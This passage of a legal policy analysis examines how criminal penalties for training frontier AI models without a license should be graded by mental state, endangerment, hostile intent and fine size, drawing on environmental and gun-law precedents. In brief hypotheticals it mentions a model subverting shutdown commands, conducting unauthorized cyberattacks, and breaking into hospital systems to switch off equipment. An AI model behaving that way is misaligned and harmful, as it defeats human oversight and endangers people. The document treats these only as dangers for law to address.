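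A cloud company that rents out the chips has even less reason to know whether its customer has a license. The Ninth Circuit once required proof that a person moving hazardous waste knew the receiving facility had no permit, because the facility could more easily check. If a licensing law covers cloud companies at all, it should likewise require proof that they knew their customer had no license.

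A knowing felony should therefore require the accused to have known both that the run had used, or was practically certain to use, more than 10^26 operations and that the developer had no license for it. The bill should add that the accused need not have known that a license was required. It should also define the required knowledge by the number of operations rather than by "the license threshold". Otherwise a manager who knew the exact size of the run could claim that he had never heard of a threshold.

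This wording also determines when the felony begins. Suppose the manager first learns that the example run will pass the threshold on day 20, when the run has used about 6.7 × 10^25 operations and has 70 days left. He commits the felony only if he then lets the run continue.

### Willfulness

The closest precedent for a willful licensing offense is the Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols in Ohio, promised to file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's license. He knew he was breaking the law, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew gun dealers needed a federal license. The Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three, holding that a willful violation required knowledge that the conduct was unlawful, but not knowledge of the licensing rule.

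Justice Scalia asked in dissent which law a defendant had to know he was breaking. On the majority's reasoning, he wrote, Bryan could be guilty of unlicensed dealing merely because he knew his car was double-parked during a sale. Similarly, a developer might never have heard of the training license but know that the generators powering its chips broke a local pollution rule. A prosecutor could argue that this knowledge made the unlicensed training willful.

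Two earlier cases required prosecutors to prove more. After losing $160,000 at blackjack, Waldemar Ratzlaf bought cashier's checks for $10,000 or less from several banks, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount. Federal law forbids splitting transactions to avoid a report, but in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting them was unlawful. The Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains that a defendant had to know about his own duty as well as the bank's duty to report. Congress responded later that year by removing the willfulness requirement from this offense.

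In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), an airline pilot had stopped filing tax returns and said he believed wages were not income. The Court held that an honest misunderstanding of a tax duty, however unreasonable, is a defense to a charge of willfulness. A second jury convicted him anyway, which suggests the defense is hard to win when the belief is far-fetched.

The Supreme Court distinguished both cases in *Bryan*. It reasoned that tax and banking rules are so technical that they could trap people whose conduct seems innocent, whereas Bryan knew his conduct was illegal. A developer would argue that rules for counting operations are just as technical. If a bill says only "willfully", the courts will have to choose between these precedents.

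The bill can define a willful violation as one by a person who knows that carrying out the run without a license is unlawful. This is close to the reading Scalia preferred. Prosecutors would not have to show that the executive could cite the statute, but proof that the executive knew a pollution rule had been broken would not be enough.

### A developer that continues training an existing model

Suppose a company lawfully trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. It now spends 90 days training the model further, using another 3 × 10^26 operations. The managers know the size of the run and know they have no license. They honestly believe they don't need one, because the statute requires a license to "train a model" and their model already exists.

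A felony set at either recklessness or knowledge would cover these managers, since their only mistake is about the law. A felony set at willfulness would not, whether the court followed *Bryan* or *Cheek*. The difference between those cases would matter only if the managers knew that something else about the run was illegal. Under all three versions, the company would still owe a civil penalty and the agency could seal the model.

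It is hard to say that these managers deserve a felony conviction. The extra training may make the model just as dangerous as a new one, and a company of this size can afford good legal advice. But its lawyers may have given it a plausible answer that turned out to be wrong. Such advice can show that a defendant did not act willfully, but it is no defense to an offense that requires only knowledge of the facts.

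Congress could prevent most of these cases by defining training compute as California's SB 53 does, which counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other major changes together with the original training. The managers would then have little room for an honest mistake.

The agency could deal with the remaining doubts by answering written questions before a run begins. Federal courts already recognize a defense for people who reasonably rely on an official's statement that their conduct is legal. The managers in *Weitzenhoff* tried to use this defense, but no official had told them they could pump sludge into the ocean. A licensing law could require the agency to reply within two weeks, and could protect any developer that described its run truthfully and followed the answer. A felony for knowing violations would then be much less harsh, because a company with doubts could settle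 them before spending money on the run.

### Recklessness and uncertain forecasts

Knowledge is an awkward standard to apply to a forecast. Suppose a company plans to stop a training run at 8.5 × 10^25 operations, but its engineers warn that the total could be 30% higher or lower, or anywhere from about 6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. They put the chance of passing the threshold at one in five. The executive in charge reads this and approves the run without getting a license or setting an automatic stop. The final count is 1.05 × 10^26.

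She did not know the run would pass the threshold, since she had been told it probably wouldn't. But she saw the risk and accepted it, which is more than carelessness. A jury would probably find the risk unjustified if an automatic stop would have set the company's training back only a few days. Without a recklessness tier, the most serious charge available would be the misdemeanor for gross negligence.

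The argument prosecutors sometimes make in such cases, that the defendant chose not to find out the truth, would not work here. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant both to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court said that recklessness was not enough.

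The Clean Water Act has no recklessness tier, probably because pollution cases seldom depend on a forecast. A plant manager can usually tell whether waste is going into the river. The negligence offense already covers reckless polluters, so Congress may have seen little need for another tier when it rewrote the penalties in 1987.

The word "willfully" is not a safe substitute for a recklessness tier, even though courts have sometimes read it broadly. According to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, one appeals court held in 1993 that reckless disregard of a legal duty counted as willfulness under the law at issue in *Ratzlaf*, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside. The Supreme Court noted in *Bryan* that some courts have accepted "careless disregard" as willfulness, but those were civil cases about revoking gun dealers' licenses.

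The objection to a recklessness felony is strongest when the sentence is long, as in the 2026 bill that would allow 20 years in prison. The executive in the example took a gamble she expected to win, which is less blameworthy than deciding to break the law. Jurors would judge the gamble knowing she had lost, and might think the outcome was more predictable than it was. The *Model Penal Code* treats recklessly putting another person in danger of death as only a misdemeanor.

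Long prison sentences could also make companies less careful. The engineers' written estimate would be the main evidence against the executive. If such a document could help put her in prison for many years, she might tell them to stop writing estimates down. The statute could reduce this temptation by protecting a developer that acts on the warning, such as one that sets an automatic stop low enough to allow for the error.

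Recklessness should still be a felony, because the executive made a choice that the head of training, who had no running total, did not make. Its maximum penalty should be well below that for knowing violations.

### One felony or two above recklessness

Congress could create separate felonies for knowing and willful violations, with a longer maximum sentence for willful ones. Or it could create a single felony for knowing violations and let judges consider willfulness at sentencing.

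A single felony makes trials simpler because the jury has to decide only what the manager knew about the operations and the license, which the company's records may show. Evidence of the manager's knowledge of the law may consist mainly of confidential legal advice that the company will fight to keep out of court. A single felony also gives managers less reason to avoid asking lawyers, since ignorance of the law would not lower the maximum sentence.

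The drawback is that one maximum sentence has to cover two very different offenders. If it is long enough for a company that read the law and trained in secret, managers who misread the rule on continued training would face it too. A judge would probably give them much less, but a prosecutor could still use the maximum to press them into a plea. At sentencing, the government would have to prove willfulness only by a preponderance of the evidence. Judges would also have few earlier sentences to compare, because there are so few frontier developers.

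The gun law in *Bryan* shows that the choice of mental state need not affect the maximum sentence. It sets the same five-year maximum for some offenses that require knowledge and others that require willfulness. Congress added the willfulness requirement in 1986 to protect law-abiding people from accidental violations, not to single out the worst offenders. The 1979 export law, by contrast, doubled the maximum for willful violations.

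A combined design would suit unlicensed training better than either of these. The basic felony would require knowledge of the two facts, and the maximum sentence would rise if the jury also found that the defendant knew the training was unlawful. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a jury has to decide any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction. Only prosecutors seeking the longer sentence would need evidence that the defendant knew the training was unlawful, and jurors who doubted that he knew could still convict him of the basic felony.

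### When a statute is silent

If the bill makes unlicensed training a crime without naming a mental state, judges will have to make all these choices. Under *Staples*, a statute's silence alone doesn't remove the need to prove a mental state. Courts consider how dangerous the activity is, whether ordinary people would expect it to be regulated, and how long the sentence could be. For unlicensed training, the possible danger favors strict liability, while a long sentence favors requiring knowledge.

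In 1968 Congress made it a crime to deal in guns without a license, punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute did not specify a mental state. The Supreme Court later observed that this arguably made every unlicensed dealer strictly liable, even one who believed he was acting lawfully. Congress added the word "willfully" in 1986.

Judges can also change their minds about where an existing mental state applies. For decades, appeals courts held that a person could be convicted of possessing a gun as a member of a prohibited group without knowing that he belonged to it. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), and many prisoners then challenged their convictions. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Court required proof that doctors charged with illegally prescribing drugs knew their prescriptions were unauthorized. A developer could cite *Ruan*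 to argue that "knowingly" training without a license means knowing that the training is unauthorized. Under that reading, the managers who misunderstood the rule on continued training would be innocent of the knowing felony. To make them guilty, Congress would have to state in the statute that ignorance of the license requirement is no defense.

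## Raising penalties for danger and for hostile intent

A manager who knowingly trains without a license commits the same felony whether he is building a translation tool or a model that he expects to help people make nerve gas. The Clean Water Act already raises the penalty above that for an ordinary felony when polluters know they are putting someone in danger, and the Atomic Energy Act does so when people intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

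### The elements of knowing endangerment

Section 309(c)(3) of the Clean Water Act adds a requirement to the ordinary knowing felony. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knew, when he committed the violation, that he was "thereby" putting somebody else in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but need not prove that anyone was hurt. Serious injury includes extreme pain, unconsciousness, lasting disfigurement and the lasting loss of a physical or mental function.

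An individual is responsible only for what he was actually aware of or believed, and prosecutors can't attribute a colleague's knowledge to him. They can use circumstantial evidence to prove his awareness or belief, including steps he took to shield himself from relevant information. If an executive told her safety team to stop sending her test results, a jury could infer from the order that she already knew what the results would show.

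The Act also provides a defense if the endangered person consented to a danger that was a reasonably foreseeable hazard of the job. This defense would be of little use in an AI law, because the people most at risk from a dangerous model are strangers who never consented to the danger.

### What courts have accepted

Few cases concern section 309(c)(3) itself, but decisions under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, are also useful. That law has a nearly identical offense with the same maximum penalties, according to EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)*.

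The First Circuit's *United States v. John Borowski* (1992) shows how much can depend on the word "thereby". Borowski owned a Massachusetts company that nickel-plated mirrors for aerospace guidance systems. His employees used buckets to move spent nickel solution and nitric acid from tanks to sinks that drained into the public sewer. The workers suffered nosebleeds, chest pains, blisters and burns. A jury convicted Borowski and his company after an 18-day trial.

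The appeals court assumed that Borowski knew about both the illegal discharge and the danger, but it still ordered an acquittal. The danger to the employees came from handling the chemicals rather than from the discharge into the sewer, so they would have faced it even if the sinks had been plugged or they had been pouring the waste into drums for lawful treatment. The judges found the wording of the Clean Water Act ambiguous and read it in the defendants' favor, partly because the Act protects water and other laws protect workers.

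*United States v. Villegas* (1991), in the Eastern District of New York, concerned the likelihood of harm. Eighth-graders on a Staten Island field trip found glass vials of blood on a beach. The city collected about seventy, five of which contained hepatitis B. Investigators traced them to a Brooklyn laboratory whose co-owner, Geronimo Villegas, had hidden vials among the rocks of a river wall beside his apartment building. A jury convicted him on two counts of knowing endangerment, but Judge Korman acquitted him of both.

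Korman had to decide how likely the defendant must think the harm is. The hazardous waste law requires him to believe that his conduct is "substantially certain" to cause danger. Congress left those words out of the Clean Water Act because a Senate committee thought they discouraged prosecutions. Korman settled on knowledge of a "high probability", which is easier to prove but still demanding. The government's own virologist had testified that a cut from a broken, infected vial would very probably cause infection, but that the risk of such a cut was low. (An appeals court later overturned Villegas's remaining convictions because it did not consider a person to be a "point source" of pollution.)

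Courts have been more willing to uphold convictions under the hazardous waste law. The Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Protex Industries, Inc.* (1989) involved a Colorado company whose employees cleaned used chemical drums without adequate protection. At least two of them developed a disorder that affects personality and self-control. The court accepted that an illness this slow could count as serious injury. It also approved a definition of "imminent danger" that covered any condition reasonably expected to cause death or serious injury if nobody corrected it. It read "substantially certain" as describing the defendant's required belief rather than the required likelihood of injury.

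In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Hansen* (2001), managers kept a bankrupt chemical plant in Georgia running while they looked for a buyer. Wastewater containing mercury and caustic chemicals covered the floors where employees worked. The evidence of the managers' knowledge included worker complaints, a citation for a willful safety violation, and 22 reports, sent to the chief executive over about six months, that listed 110 permit violations. The managers could not claim that the workers had consented, because the company had suspended nine people who refused to repair a pump under one of the flooded rooms. The same owner's plant in North Carolina did not have these dangers.

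The clearest case is ELR's *United States v. Elias* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a fertilizer company's owner. He had sent workers into a tank that held cyanide waste, and one of them suffered permanent brain damage. In all three successful prosecutions, the people in danger were working right beside the chemicals.

### Why this wording would rarely fit a training run

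On day 45 of the example run, the model is a set of files in a data center. Before it can hurt anyone, someone may have to steal it or the company may have to release it, and then a user may have to build a weapon that works. Similarly, Villegas's vials had to wash ashore, break and cut somebody to do harm.

Suppose the manager believes there is a 1% chance that the model will help someone kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but 1% is not a high probability, so under *Villegas* he would not be guilty of knowing endangerment. A manager who thought a leaking tank would probably burn one worker could be guilty. The test works for chemical tanks, but it works badly for an unlikely catastrophe because it depends on how likely serious harm is, not on how many people would be affected.

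A developer could also borrow Borowski's argument and say that the model would have been just as dangerous with a license. Prosecutors would have to show that the agency would have refused the license or imposed conditions that removed the danger. They could seldom prove this if the developer never applied.

The wording would fit a few cases. If a manager knew that a model in training had broken into a hospital's computers and begun switching off equipment, and he kept the run going, he would be putting patients in imminent danger. But a statute written for this situation would miss most of the risks that lead legislators to propose licensing.

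Redefining "imminent" would deal with timing, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the harm was likely. OSHA's *Imminent Danger* explains that the federal workplace safety law covers dangers reasonably expected to cause death or serious harm either immediately or before normal enforcement can remove them. An AI law could similarly define a danger as imminent if a model might do harm before the agency could seal it.

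Civil law is sometimes more flexible than criminal law about potential harm. *"Potential For Harm" As The Enforcement Standard For Section 7003* (Trilling, 1981) discusses the role of such harm in government suits over hazardous waste. Potential danger may be a good reason to order a cleanup, but it is a weaker reason to imprison someone.

### Four substitutes for imminent danger

Congress could replace imminent danger with an aggravating fact that suits AI training better. Each fact in the table would raise the maximum sentence for someone who had already committed the basic knowing felony.

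| Aggravating fact | Ease of proof | Vagueness | Risk of overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing after the agency finds the run dangerous | Easy | Low, if the law lists the dangers | The agency may misuse its findings |
| Training after the agency denies a license on safety grounds | Easy | Low | Small, but developers may avoid applying |
| Knowingly removing required safeguards | Fairly easy, if logs survive | Low, if the law lists the safeguards | The law may catch legitimate testing |
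| Knowing of a substantial risk of a defined catastrophe | Hard | High | The law may punish people for general warnings about AI |

To make a danger finding, the agency would examine a particular run and send the developer a written explanation of why it was dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a similar power. According to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. If disobeying such an order could add years to a prison sentence, the law would have to define "too dangerous".

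A 1974 law on ships that threaten to pollute the high seas offers two useful safeguards. The US Code's *§1481. Violations; penalties* (2001) makes willfully refusing an order a misdemeanor, but gives a defense to anyone who used all due diligence to comply. For certain substances, the US Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* requires the government to show that they could reasonably pose a "grave and imminent danger". An AI agency should likewise have to justify its finding of danger.

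The developer also needs a quick way to challenge the finding in court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that some meaningful review must be available before an agency's decision can serve as an element of a crime. Review would also make it harder for an administration to use danger findings against companies it dislikes. But the agency can't make a finding about a training run it doesn't know about.

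A license denial is a useful basis for a higher penalty because the agency has already studied the developer's plan. The higher penalty should apply only if the denial letter gives safety reasons, since the agency might also refuse an application over an unpaid fee. But a developer expecting a refusal could avoid this penalty by never applying. Congress could reduce that temptation by keeping the maximum close to the one for willful unlicensed training, which would cover a developer that knew the law and trained in secret.

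Removing safeguards could mean connecting an isolated cluster to the internet or switching off the software that detects attempts to steal the model. An unlicensed developer has no license conditions to break, so the law itself would need to list the safeguards required for every run above the threshold. It would also need an exception for documented tests, because researchers often disable a model's protections to find out what it can do.

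Knowledge of a possible catastrophe is the only one of the four that both addresses the danger directly and can apply to a hidden training run. Congress could define the catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Defining a substantial risk is harder, because experts disagree widely about the chance that a given model will cause such an incident. After *Protex*, a court might not strike the wording down as too vague, but two juries could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

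This option could also punish executives for speaking openly about danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A prosecutor could quote that statement against any of them after an unlicensed training run, while an executive who had always dismissed the danger would be less at risk of the higher penalty.

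Congress could avoid this by requiring knowledge of a test result instead of a general belief about AI. The higher penalty would apply to someone who kept training a model despite knowing that a test of it, or of an earlier version, had revealed a listed capability. The list could include two examples from the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*: subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Developers might respond by testing less, so the law should require the tests and let juries treat a decision to skip them as evidence of knowledge.

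Danger findings and denials on safety grounds are the best basis for the higher tier, because each warns the developer about a specific run. The test-result version would be a useful addition for runs the agency never sees. Removing safeguards fits better as a separate offense, since a developer can also do it during a licensed run.

### Punishing risk when nobody is hurt

Critics could say that all these options punish people too severely for harm that never happened. The federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter is eight years. If an AI law copied the 15-year maximum for knowing endangerment, an executive whose model hurt nobody could receive a longer sentence than someone whose gross carelessness killed a person. The danger may also never have existed, and after a harmless training run there may be no way to find out.

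Congress considered this problem when it created the hazardous waste offense. A 1979 Senate report, quoted by the Eleventh Circuit, said the law should not unjustly convict people for "difficult business judgments" made without guilty knowledge. But it also said the offense was meant for the occasional defendant who showed no respect for human life and avoided a disaster only by luck. On that view, such a defendant should still face serious punishment.

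With AI, lawmakers have a further reason to punish risk before it leads to harm. If a model helps somebody start a pandemic, convicting its developer will not undo the deaths. A penalty that applied only after a catastrophe would also be a weak deterrent, because a developer who thinks a catastrophe unlikely would expect to keep the profits and avoid the penalty.

This is a good argument for punishing some risks before anyone is hurt, but not for basing a long sentence on a jury's guess about how likely a disaster was. A developer who trains after being denied a license has at least ignored a warning from the agency responsible for judging the danger, which is blameworthy even if the agency was too cautious. If people die, prosecutors can also consider homicide charges.

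### Intent to injure the country or help a foreign one

Part of the Atomic Energy Act's approach to hostile intent suits AI well. Someone who trains a model in order to attack the American power grid is more blameworthy, and more dangerous to leave free, than someone who skips the license to save time.

The phrase "injure the United States" is too narrow, though, because it might not cover a plan to attack a foreign city. An AI law should also cover anyone who trains a model with the intent to kill or seriously injure people in any country.

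The other half of the atomic provision, intent to "secure an advantage to any foreign nation", is too broad. It makes no exception for allies and doesn't require the United States to lose anything. The Supreme Court read similar words in the Espionage Act literally in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), refusing to distinguish friendly countries from enemies because a friendly government may not stay friendly. This breadth matters less in nuclear law, where helping another country build a reactor or a bomb plainly affects national security, but AI has many more peaceful uses. If an American company and a Canadian university deliberately skipped the license when training a large weather model to help Canadian farmers, they could face life in prison under the atomic wording.

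Three changes would keep ordinary international research out of this tier:

- The law should require purpose, so that helping the foreign government is the defendant's conscious aim. A company that publishes a model knows that foreign governments will download it, but that is rarely why the company publishes it.
- The advantage should be a military or intelligence advantage over the United States. Better weather forecasts or cancer research would not count.
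- The beneficiary should be a foreign government or someone acting for it, rather than a "nation", which could include its farmers and universities.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 helps with the last of these. It punishes stealing trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government, its agents, or organizations it substantially owns or controls. In 2025, prosecutors used it to charge Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over files about the company's AI chips and software. But the 1996 law covers people who merely know that a foreign government will benefit, so a licensing law should borrow its definitions but not its mental state requirement.

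Congress could instead list the hostile countries. A list would give clear notice, but it would go out of date, as the Court in *Gorin* feared, and could cast suspicion on researchers with ties to those countries. The bill should say that hiring foreign staff, publishing results or working with a foreign university does not by itself prove hostile intent. Prosecutors would then need evidence such as payments, instructions from an intelligence service or plans to hand over the model. They would rarely have such evidence but could still charge the basic felony.

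### A developer that trains after a denial

Suppose the company in the example applies for a license and the agency refuses. The agency explains in a letter that a smaller model with the same design gave testers workable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that the company's security would not stop a determined thief. The chief executive reads the letter and orders the run anyway. The run lasts 90 days, but the agency discovers it and seals the model before anyone outside the company can use it.

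If the law had copied section 309(c)(3), the chief executive would probably escape the higher penalty. She could say she thought theft was unlikely, and prosecutors would struggle to prove she believed otherwise. Under a tier based on denials, they would have to prove the basic felony and that she knew the agency had refused the license for safety reasons, but not how likely a disaster was.

If she told the head of training that the application was still pending, he is guilty of the basic felony, because he knew how large the run was and that the company had no license. But he did not know about the denial, and the law should follow section 309 and not attribute her knowledge to him.

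The company might appeal the denial and train while it waits. In *Hansen*, Georgia revoked the plant's wastewater discharge permit in September 1993, but the company's appeal suspended the revocation and the plant kept running. An appeal should not give temporary permission to a developer that has never had a license, so the bill should state that a denial remains in force during an appeal. If the court later rules that the agency had no reasonable basis for its safety finding, the higher penalty should no longer apply, but the basic felony should remain because the company still trained without a license.

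The chief executive might also say that she fixed the security problems before starting the run. That should not be a defense to the higher charge, because the agency never had a chance to check the repairs and almost any defendant could make the same claim. A judge could still take real improvements into account at sentencing. The bill should limit the higher penalty to runs that are substantially the same as the one the agency refused. If the company had dropped the refused model and trained a weather model instead, she could not have learned from the denial whether the new run was dangerous.

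## Setting fines and prison terms

Section 309 of the Clean Water Act would cap the fine for the company whose chief executive ignored the denial at $4.5 million for 90 days of knowing violations, which is less than the company spends on computing in one day. Grading penalties by mental state ranks offenders correctly, but each penalty must also be large enough to matter to the company or person who pays it.

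### What counts as one violation

The Clean Water Act and the Atomic Energy Act set penalties for each day of violation. This works well for a leak, because a longer leak usually does more damage, but less well for a training run. If the company in the example rented twice as many chips, it would finish the same model in 45 days and halve its maximum penalty. The penalty also depends on when the count begins. S. 2938 would charge at least $1 million a day, but LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the violation as deploying a system without complying, so the days spent training it would not add to the penalty.

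If the penalty were a fixed sum for each run, the company would owe the same amount however fast it trained. But a developer that passed the threshold by 1% would owe as much as one that reached three times the threshold. A company with five unlicensed models might also argue that they all came from one long run, so the statute would have to define where a run begins and ends.

A charge for each 10^24 operations above the threshold, like the per-barrel penalty for oil spills, avoids both problems. At $5 million a unit, the company in the example would owe $1 billion. However, the developer whose engineer left three days out of the count would owe $25 million, while one that deliberately trained to 1.01 × 10^26 operations would owe only $5 million, so the rate would have to rise with fault.

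Congress could also penalize each day that a developer keeps the model. Hazardous waste law has a similar rule for storage. Southern Union, a natural gas company, stored liquid mercury without a permit from September 2002 to October 2004. According to Justia's *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), probation officers multiplied the maximum fine of $50,000 a day by 762 days to get $38.1 million. At $1 million a day, a developer that hid an unlicensed model for the same number of days would owe $762 million.

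A daily fine would give the developer a strong reason to come forward early. The fine should start only when the developer knows, or should know, that its training run passed the threshold, and stop when it reports the run and seals the model. Otherwise, a company that passed the threshold unknowingly because of a hidden meter fault would owe money for every day the agency took to review its late application.

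Operations are the fairest unit for most civil penalties. Daily penalties work better against a company that ignores an order to stop or hides a finished model. For prison terms, each run should count as one offense. If each day were a separate felony carrying three years, a manager could in theory face 270 years for the example run. A judge would probably not impose that, but a prosecutor could use the threat of it to extract a guilty plea.

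### What the old amounts would mean for a $500 million run

The table applies the penalty amounts in existing law, and the amount in S. 2938, to all 90 days of the example run. For export control, it counts the run as a single transaction.

| Source of the amount | Calculation | Total | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, civil maximum as enacted | $25,000 × 90 | $2.25 million | 0.45% |
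| Clean Water Act, top fine for a knowing violation | $50,000 × 90 | $4.5 million | 0.9% |
| Clean Water Act, current civil maximum | $68,445 × 90 | $6.2 million | 1.2% |
| Atomic Energy Act, current civil maximum | $372,240 × 90 | $33.5 million | 6.7% |
| S. 2938, minimum penalty | $1 million × 90 | $90 million | 18% |
| Export control, current fixed amount | $374,474 × 1 | $374,474 | 0.07% |
| Export control, twice the transaction value | $500 million × 2 | $1 billion | 200% |

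The current figures date from January 2025. In April 2026 the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* told agencies to skip that year's increase because a government shutdown had left no consumer price figure for October 2025. eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* (2026) still listed $68,445 in July. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) confirmed that the agency's maximum would stay at $372,240.

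Even adjusted for inflation, the Clean Water Act's penalty amounts would be no more than a small fee for training without a license. The atomic energy amount is higher, but an AI agency could not rely on it without a power like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down a reactor. Most boards would take a penalty of $1 million a day seriously, but Congress should make that amount a maximum, not a minimum as in S. 2938.

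Consumer prices are also a poor index for AI penalties. The Clean Water Act's daily civil maximum has grown about 2.7-fold since 1987, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold every year. A fixed sum that looks severe when Congress passes the law could soon look trivial. The inflation law adjusts only penalties with a specific dollar amount (FCC, 2026), but a penalty set as a share of the training run's cost would rise with that cost.

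### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of getting caught. For a company that thinks this way, the penalty deters only if:

penalty > gain from the violation ÷ chance of getting caught

Suppose applying for a license would have left the company's chips idle for 60 days. At $5.6 million a day, skipping the application saves about $333 million. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $667 million to deter it. Neither the Clean Water Act's $6.2 million nor the $90 million under S. 2938 would be enough, even if the company were certain of getting caught. A $1 billion penalty would work as long as the company thought the chance was above one in three.

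If the penalty also includes taking away a model that cost $500 million, a fine of about $167 million is enough at the same 50% chance of getting caught. The formula leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the managers' fear of prison, both of which reduce the fine needed. It also leaves out the value of beating a competitor to market, which increases the fine needed and could be far greater than the savings on idle chips. The formula applies only to deliberate violations. A company that doesn't know it is over the threshold isn't weighing the fine against the gain, so there is little reason to threaten it with $1 billion.

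### Cost, revenue or gain

The cost of the run is a practical basis for the largest penalties, because the company has spent most of the money by the time anyone investigates. But a developer that owns its chips might report only its electricity bill. Rental prices also vary widely, so the 211 million chip-hours that Epoch AI's method gives for the example run would cost about $317 million at $1.50 an hour and $633 million at $3. The statute should require the agency to publish a standard price and apply it to all developers, including those that own their chips.

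A penalty set as a share of revenue, as in Article 101 of the EU AI Act, reflects what a company can afford but little about the violation. For the same run, a 3% penalty would be $12 billion for a technology group with $400 billion in annual revenue, but only $3 million for a new, investor-funded developer with $100 million in revenue. Revenue works better as a second ceiling, for companies so large that the cost of one run hardly matters. The ceiling should be based on the revenue of the whole corporate group, or the parent could put its training in a subsidiary with no sales.

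Congress could also base the fine on what the company gained or what others lost. A general federal statute already does this for crimes.

### The general fines statute

Section 3571 of Title 18 sets the maximum fine for a federal crime at the greatest of three amounts: the fine named in the statute that defines the crime, a general amount for that class of crime, and twice the gain or loss from the crime. For organizations, the general amount is $500,000 for a felony and $200,000 for a Class A misdemeanor that causes no death, according to govinfo's *Title 18*. For individuals, the amounts are $250,000 and $100,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §3571*.

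If Congress made unlicensed training a felony without specifying a fine, the company in the example could owe $500,000, which would pay for a little over two hours of computing. Congress can set a fine lower than the general one only if the new law expressly exempts the offense from section 3571.

A fine of twice the gain avoids the low caps when the offender has already made money, but it is weakest when the agency catches a violation early. It worked against Cadence because the Chinese customer had paid for the illegal exports. A developer caught on day 90, by contrast, has sold nothing. Prosecutors could point to a jump in the company's valuation or the money it saved by not waiting for a license. The company would answer that a valuation is not income, and that it could have earned the same money from a licensed model. If the agency seals the model before anyone uses it, there may be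 no loss to double either.

A judge can also decline to use the provision if calculating the gain or loss would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing, according to the statute quoted by the Justice Department (2024). A dispute between experts over the value of an unreleased model could easily do that. An AI law should therefore set its own maximum fine for companies, based on the standard cost of the computing, and leave section 3571 as an alternative for models that have already earned a lot of money.

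### *Southern Union* and the jury

The amount of a criminal fine can also depend on facts that a jury must decide. At Southern Union's trial, the jury found that the company had stored mercury illegally during a period of about two years, but did not specify the number of days. The judge treated the verdict as covering all 762 days and imposed a $6 million fine and a $12 million "community service obligation", according to Taft's *Right to Jury Trial Applies to Environmental Criminal Fines*.

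The Supreme Court reversed in 2012 by six votes to three, extending *Apprendi* to criminal fines. *Imposition of criminal fine implicates Sixth Amendment right to jury trial* (Mandiberg, 2012) explains that a jury must find any fact that could raise a substantial fine above what its verdict alone supports. The verdict against Southern Union supported only one day's fine of $50,000.

Suppose prosecutors charge the company in the example with a knowing violation because a manager learned on day 20 that the run would pass the threshold. At $50,000 a day, the maximum fine for the remaining 70 days is $3.5 million. If the jury decides only whether the company is guilty, the judge may have to treat the crime as lasting one day, so the verdict form should also require the jury to state the number of days. If the fine depends on operations, cost or gain, the jury has to decide that figure too.

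A simple formula would also be easier for jurors, who can multiply chip-hours by a published price but would struggle to value a secret model. A company may find it awkward to deny that it broke the law while arguing about how much it gained, so a judge could let the jury decide guilt first and hear evidence about the amount afterward. Civil penalties are easier to administer because, under *Tull*, Congress can leave the amount to the judge.

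### The Excessive Fines Clause

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines". The main precedent is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government sought to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that taking the whole sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the offense, for which the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000. The money was lawful, he was using it to repay a lawful debt, and his failure to report it had deprived the government only of information.

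A developer that trains without a license deprives the agency of information and of the chance to refuse permission or require better security. A court would probably allow a very large fine against the company that trained after a denial on safety grounds. A minimum fine of $1 million a day would be harder to defend in court if applied to the careful developer with the hidden meter fault, which would owe at least $34 million for its 34 days. A maximum that rises with fault is legally safer, and Congress could strengthen it by stating in the statute why it considers unlicensed training dangerous.

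The Excessive Fines Clause also covers civil penalties and forfeitures that are at least partly punishment, as the Court held in *Austin v. United States* (1993). A judge might therefore count the value of a forfeited model along with the fine. Sealing a model for a safety review is less likely to count, because its purpose is protection. The Court has not decided whether the clause protects companies or whether judges must consider what a defendant can afford. Drafters should assume that a large developer will raise both questions.

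### Maximum prison terms and likely sentences

Federal judges rarely impose the maximum sentence. They start from the sentencing guidelines, which convert each crime into an offense level and then into a range of months. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, but judges must still calculate the range.

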